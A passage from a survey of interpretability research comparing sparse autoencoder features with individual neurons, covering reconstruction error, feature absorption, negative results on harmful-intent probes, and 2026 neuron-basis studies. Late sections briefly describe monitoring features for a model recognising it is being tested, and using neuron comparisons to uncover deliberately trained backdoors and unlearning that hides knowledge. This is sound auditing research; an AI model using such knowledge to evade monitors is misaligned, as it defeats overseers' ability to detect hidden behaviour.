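Researchers now studied learned directions instead of neurons, but they examined them in much the same way. A known method makes GPT-2 XL write angrily by adding the difference between its activations on "Anger" and "Calm" to its residual stream. In 2024 Arthur Conmy and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, looked for the features behind this method. They identified an anger feature from its top activating texts and its logit attribution, two of the checks in Nanda's original post. Adding that feature alone worked better than adding the full difference. The same approach gave mixed results for a vector about weddings,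 where the features that looked relevant left out something important.

Bricken and colleagues found kinds of feature that were already familiar from neurons. Their features for base64 and DNA sequences match Nanda's context neurons, and another feature predicts the "19" in "COVID-19", much as a trigram neuron would.

The website Neuronpedia also moved from neurons to SAE features. It began in 2023 as a game in which players wrote and voted on explanations of neurons, using data from Neuroscope and OpenAI's automated explanations. Nanda liked it but warned that many neurons had no single meaning, and suggested a button for marking a neuron as a "polysemantic mess". Cunningham offered the site a set of dictionary features to use in place of neurons. Neuronpedia later dropped the game and became a research tool for SAEs, where visitors can type a sentence and see which features activate.

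### Doubts about the dictionaries

An SAE never rebuilds its input exactly, and what it leaves out may affect the model's predictions. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of the smaller Pythia model with the SAE's reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty.) In the one-layer Anthropic model, using the reconstruction increased the loss 21% as much as deleting the MLP layer did, and about 5.5% as much with the largest dictionary.

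The percentage of loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is. The SAE for GPT-2 XL raised the model's loss from 2.88 to 3.06. This counts as recovering about 97.5% of the loss only because the baseline is deleting the residual stream at that layer, which raises the loss above 10.

The number of features also depends on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature in a dictionary of 512 features, three in a dictionary of 4,096 (one of them mainly for digits), and many more in a dictionary of 16,384. They called this feature splitting and suspected that larger dictionaries come closer to an ideal set of very specific features. Nanda had warned that a model might similarly have no neuron for hexadecimal text because it has a separate neuron for each hexadecimal digit.

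Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose "country" and "Canada" are features at right angles, and both are present at strength 1 whenever a text mentions Canada. Using both adds 2 to the L1 penalty, while a single merged direction adds only √2 (about 1.41). The SAE therefore tends to learn a Canada feature that also carries the information about countries, and its country feature stays at zero on "Canada". The country feature's top texts would still look consistent, because the texts about Canada don't activate it and so don't appear among them. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an inactive feature therefore doesn't prove the information is absent.

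If SAEs found the features a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With about 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. TopK SAEs varied more than those with the L1 penalty. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a milder reading. The features that don't recur have little individual effect on the model, and they lie mostly in regions of activation space that do recur, much as two people can draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. On this account, an SAE reliably finds the region, but the directions it picks there, which are what a catalogue of features would list, are partly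 arbitrary.

Features can also look meaningful in a network that has learned nothing. When Bricken and colleagues checked for this by shuffling their model's weights, the SAE found many features for single tokens, but the researchers could make little sense of the others. Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a larger test on Pythia models of many sizes in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). In many settings, SAEs on randomly initialised models got automated explanation scores similar to those on trained ones. The two results are compatible because a feature that activates on one token is easy to explain, so it can score well without reflecting anything the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead fish, reports similar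 false findings outside SAEs, from probes and even causal tests.

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE. One version fixed the feature directions at random values, another let them move only a little from their random start, and a third fixed the encoder's weights. On Gemma 2 2B, these partly randomised SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing specific facts. The usual scores therefore barely distinguish the two kinds of SAE. This doesn't show that trained features are random, because the rest of each SAE still learned from the data.

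The same study built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some common and some very rare. Four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Rare features add little to the reconstruction error, so an SAE can miss most of them and still appear to work well. Many of the features in Nanda's lists, such as the name of a particular battle, would be rare.

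### The negative results of 2025

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check SAE features against, so Nanda's team tested whether SAEs were useful for detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Smith, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and colleagues reported the results in 2025. The team trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, which included new jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards) and harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request for synonyms of that text's key words. They expected a classifier based on a few SAE features to perform better on the new datasets, because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

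Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the residual stream did better, ranking harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly on the new data, with a score of 0.999 out of 1. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Classifiers using about 20 features could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction lost 0.002 on familiar data but 0.048 on the new data, so the reconstruction was missing some of the information the probe needed to generalise.

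SAEs did help in one way. A feature for question marks showed that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and the team corrected this before the final comparison. The linear probe also benefited from the correction, so the comparison somewhat understates the SAEs' contribution.

Other studies also found no consistent advantage for SAEs over simpler methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which Nanda also co-wrote, noted that earlier reported successes each concerned a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour. It tested SAE probes on many datasets and found that they sometimes won on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent gain. It also found that simpler methods could find flaws in a dataset too. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of two methods for making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language.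 A direction computed from the raw activations scored 84.5, and one computed from SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole difference.

Nanda's team stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs. Less than a year after Nanda's note praised the area, he and his co-authors wrote that SAEs were unlikely to bring a major advance soon and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They doubted that a model has a definite set of "true concepts" for an SAE to find. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour in a model, and thought their specific flaws were worth studying.

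### The case for keeping them

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the harmful-intent test was the wrong one. Even a perfect SAE might lose to a linear probe, because harmful intent, as a dataset labels it, may not be a simple combination of the concepts a model uses. He thought the result was evidence against a broader hope in interpretability, that classifiers built on a few understandable concepts generalise better. One author replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that such a large one suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The author added that other failed applications and problems such as absorption also contributed to the change of direction.

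Marks thinks much of the value of SAEs lies in cases where nobody has the labels to train a probe. In earlier work, he and his colleagues removed gender-related features from a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender, without using any data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that this made the demonstration less impressive but thought the argument still held for harder cases.

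Peng, Movva and colleagues defend SAEs in *Position*. They accept that SAEs may be a poor way to act on a concept that researchers already have in mind, which is what most of the negative results tested, but argue that SAEs are especially good at finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. Nanda gave the same reason in 2023 for browsing neurons instead of searching for predicted features. Finding unexpected concepts doesn't require an SAE's list of features to be complete or unique, so variation between training runs is less of a problem for this use than for building a full catalogue. Researchers would still have to confirm each discovery by other means.

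Anthropic continues to use SAEs in this exploratory way. According to *Circuits Updates* (2026), its researchers start from conversations in which a model behaved worryingly and look for active features, such as ones for distress or for the model recognising that it is being tested. They can use those features to monitor other conversations. The approach is difficult because even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words.

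One proposed remedy is to average the residual stream over a whole turn of the conversation and train an SAE on the averages. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the two on a set of turns and preferred the averaged features as a full description 77% of the time. The averaged features were worse for distinguishing one turn from nine others (74% correct against 95%) because they lose the specific words that ordinary features capture.

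## The renewed case for studying neurons, 2025–2026

Researchers who used SAE features to trace how a model reaches an answer usually compared them with the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, rather than with neurons in Nanda's sense, which are the layer's hidden units. W_out has already mixed the neurons together in that output, so its individual coordinates have no special status. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with the hidden units and found them about as good as SAE features.

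### Circuits built from neurons

A circuit is a set of a model's units that accounts for one behaviour, and the fewer units it needs, the easier it is to study. Arora and colleagues mainly tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let m be the score of the right verb form minus the score of the wrong one. To test a circuit, the researchers left its units alone, set all the others to their average activation, and computed

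faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_full is the value of m for the intact model, and m_none is its value when every unit is set to its average. If m_full is 4 and m_none is 0, a circuit that gives 3.6 has a faithfulness of 0.9. The researchers also ablated only the circuit, which should bring m down to m_none if the circuit contains everything that matters.

Llama 3.1 8B has too many neurons to ablate one by one, so the researchers estimated each neuron's effect from gradients. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on "The secretary near the cars" to its value on the plural sentence, and averages the gradient along the way. This took ten backward passes, while an alternative called RelP takes one. RelP holds the attention pattern, the normalisation factor and part of the activation function fixed at their values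 for the current text, which makes the rest of the model much closer to linear. It then multiplies the gradient by the change in the neuron's activation.

Using neurons instead of MLP outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With Integrated Gradients, neuron circuits still needed somewhat more units than circuits of SAE features. RelP closed that gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests, counting a neuron once for each position in the sentence where it matters. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons were competitive with SAE features. Neurons also need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

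Agreement in template sentences is a simple task, so Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version of Llama questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic researchers had studied the same task with cross-layer transcoders, which are trained to stand in for MLP layers. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and selected 23 whose automatic descriptions, from Transluce's earlier project, seemed especially meaningful. These 23 fell into six groups, including one for Texas, one for saying a capital and one for saying "Austin".

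Changing the neurons' activations gave the researchers better evidence than grouping them did, since someone who picks 23 neurons out of 257 by their descriptions could probably find tidy groups in many circuits. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state, and scaling a group up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

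Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In the agreement task, a circuit also needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to reach 80% faithfulness.

The agreement circuits also contain examples for problems 9.8 and 9.9, which involve finding neurons whose obvious explanation is wrong. The automatic description of one neuron's positive activations mentions the token "podem", Portuguese for "they can", and the description of its negative activations mentions references to objects or concepts. When the researchers read the texts with the strongest activations, they found plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese for the positive activations and plural subjects in English for the negative ones. Neither description mentions the plural, though that is presumably why the neuron matters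 for agreement.

### Neurons with two inputs

Neurons in Llama and most other recent models have a more complicated structure than those on Neuroscope. They are gated, meaning that each has two input vectors, w_gate and w_in. For a residual stream value r, a gated neuron contributes

Swish(w_gate · r) · (w_in · r) · w_out

Swish is similar to GELU and never goes below about −0.28. The activation is the product of the first two factors, and either can be positive or negative. If w_gate · r is 3 and w_in · r is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron pushes the residual stream in the direction opposite to w_out. If the two values are −1 and −4, both factors are negative, so the activation is about +1.1. Multiplying each factor of a·b by its gradient gives ab twice, so RelP halves the result to avoid counting the neuron's effect double.

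A list of the highest activations can miss some of these sign combinations. *GLUScope* (2026) therefore adapts Neuroscope's method to gated neurons. Gerstner and Schütze ran the open model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of its public training data. For each neuron, they recorded how often each of the four sign combinations occurs and kept the 16 strongest examples of each. The sample is about a hundredth the size of Neuroscope's larger ones, so it will contain fewer examples of rare features.

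One neuron in the last layer shows why the signs matter. Its output vector raises the score of "again", and both of its input vectors point away from "again". Because the two input vectors are so similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected their products with the residual stream to have the same sign, making the activation mostly positive. But 67.7% of activations had a positive gate and a negative second factor. These activations tended to come before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Activations with two positive factors had no visible pattern. The top texts clearly involved "again" only when both factors were negative, which happened about 17% of the time. In those texts, the activation was often at "once" in "once again". A page like Neuroscope's would have shown the texts without a pattern, because two negative factors produce much weaker activations.

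The same data are relevant to memory management (9.24). Across the model, neurons whose input and output vectors point in opposite directions tend to have an open gate (a positive w_gate · r) more often. This resembles the earlier finding in GPT-2 that almost all very frequently active neurons have nearly opposite vectors. Neither finding shows that these neurons erase anything.

### Cammarata's reinterpretation

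In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the much broader claim, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that neurons were never as tangled as the field believed. He had helped establish the opposite view through his work on OpenAI's automatic neuron explanations and as a co-author of *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay on image models that made famous a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts.

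Part of his argument concerns InceptionV1, the image model in that essay, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. When he trained a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general where a larger model has neurons for many specific cars. They didn't start combining unrelated things, although superposition predicts that they would.

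Cammarata also reinterprets the example that introduced superposition. The 2020 essay described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer, and interpreted this as a way of storing the car feature for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. His account still has to explain the three neurons Gurnee and colleagues found in a Pythia model that identify the phrase "social security" only in combination.

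Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition, since they can also arise without it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes one case in which the feature directions are at right angles but don't line up with the neurons. With two features and two neurons, both neurons could respond to both features even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A neuron with a clear meaning can also be one of many that together carry some other feature.

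For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. This way of counting favors his result, because a neuron whose poles respond to the Pacific Northwest and the east coast would count as two poles with one job each, whereas Nanda's definition would make it one neuron with two topics.

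Cammarata warns that the number depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. One neuron activates strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. He calls this pattern recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one concept and comes to respond to neighbouring ones during training. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might call it polysemantic.

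The Titanic neuron is also a case for problem 9.9. An automated tool reported several unrelated functions for it, but in many of the texts that activated the neuron, the next word was "boat". The tool used only the words before the activation, so it missed what the neuron was helping to predict.

### Goodfire's three tests

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the model's MLP layers consists of many small MLPs, called experts. A router chooses a few of them for each token, and an additional shared expert processes every token.

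The first test measured how much the model relies on weak activations. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that neurons have most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their activation range.

This makes problem 9.44, finding a neuron that is monosemantic across its whole range, less pressing. If weak activations hardly affect the output, describing only the strong ones may be enough for most purposes. The strong range also covers far more than Neuroscope displays. The top 3% of 2 billion activations would be 60 million, while a Neuroscope page shows the top 20 texts. But the test doesn't show that any neuron is monosemantic, because it leaves the weak activations unexplained.

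This result also bears somewhat on problem 9.48, about features spread so thinly that no single neuron activates much. If the model depended heavily on such features, deleting most weak activations should have done more damage. But the deletion could still remove a rare feature without much effect on the average loss, just as an SAE can miss rare features and still score well.

The pseudonymous LessWrong account inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. The study measured how many neurons 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, each need per token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other three non-mixture-of-experts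 families showed the same pattern. The number rose sixfold in Qwen3 but only 1.4-fold in Granite, whose models span a much narrower range of sizes.

If the aim is to explain everything a model does on a token, 286,000 neurons are far too many to read. The count is consistent with the 200-neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues, which only have to preserve the difference between two verb forms while all other units are held at their average. By contrast, inneratom-ai set the other neurons to zero and required predictions of every kind to stay nearly unchanged.

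The choice of model may also have made Goodfire's figure look better. The test left the shared expert untouched. If the shared expert's neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%, although 12% is enough when all of them are ranked together. Part of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons may also come from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. Nobody has run this check on the model Goodfire used, whose router depends much less on token identity.

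Goodfire's second test measures how many different things a neuron does. The researchers traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, then grouped these pathways into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. This standard differs from Nanda's, which compares the texts themselves, because texts that look unrelated can share a mode. Some neurons were polysemantic even by this standard, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

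The researchers also used random directions as baselines. A random direction mixes many neurons, so if it split into modes as neatly as a neuron, the neatness would come from the method and neurons would have no special status. Such controls matter because Heap and colleagues found that automated explanation scores can be similar for trained models and models with random weights. Using random weights tests whether the method finds meaning where the model has learned nothing. The random directions come from the same trained model as the neurons, so they test whether neurons are better units than other directions in that model.

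In the third test, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The comparison is easy because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron's topic. The description "American places" would probably do well for the Colorado neuron, though it is much too broad. Gurnee and colleagues' neuron for paper titles had a misleadingly high score for the same reason.

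The other two uses of the descriptions are more demanding. In one, a model predicted a neuron's strong activations token by token, and these predictions recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. In the other, a model used the description to write new texts, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This second result is good evidence that a description captures what activates the neuron most strongly, but it doesn't test moderate activations.

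All of these results could also depend on which texts were used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which documents Goodfire had used and listed some that might be harder, including nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The BERT study had raised a similar concern because the same neuron seemed to mean different things on different datasets. testingthewaters also proposed, as a minimum standard, that an explanation of a model's behaviour should reveal more than reading the prompt would. Even an accurate description of a neuron that activates on texts about Colorado doesn't meet this standard by itself.

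### Reading neurons by their output

Later in November, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as which texts activate them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Its automatic description doesn't mention the name.

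They read each neuron's output with the J-lens, which estimates how a change at one layer affects the model's later output, averaged over many positions in text. Logit attribution ignores the later layers, so the J-lens should work better for neurons early in the model. It is still an approximation, and Anthropic reported in October that some positions contribute very noisy estimates that distort the average. Anthropic also described an improved version that mostly discards those estimates.

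With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This is a weaker claim than monosemanticity, because the "John" neuron passes even though it activates on unrelated topics. The figure is also a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, so it can't confirm Cammarata's 90%. In a separate test, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

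Shone and Dunlap's results on factual recall are relevant to problems 9.46 and 9.47, about features that several neurons share and what happens when some of those neurons are removed. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, unlike the "social security" neurons, each of which also responds to hundreds of unrelated phrases. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable from them.

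This doesn't settle problem 9.48. The larger models in the 2026 studies may have fewer features spread thinly across many neurons than Anthropic's one-layer model, where the Arabic script feature was almost invisible in individual neurons. But a search that starts from readable neurons is poorly suited to finding such features.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful. They chose neurons by their top texts, descriptions and outputs, without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. SAE features had also done worse than a trained probe in the Google DeepMind team's test. Neurons are therefore most attractive where nobody has labels, as Marks had argued for SAEs, and unlike SAEs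 they don't require training a dictionary first. Adding a neuron's output vector steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

Some of their experiments come closer to explaining behaviour that isn't obvious from the prompt. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original to look for the source of behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained in, such as backdoors. They found that the neurons helped an auditor discover these behaviours. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped them see how.
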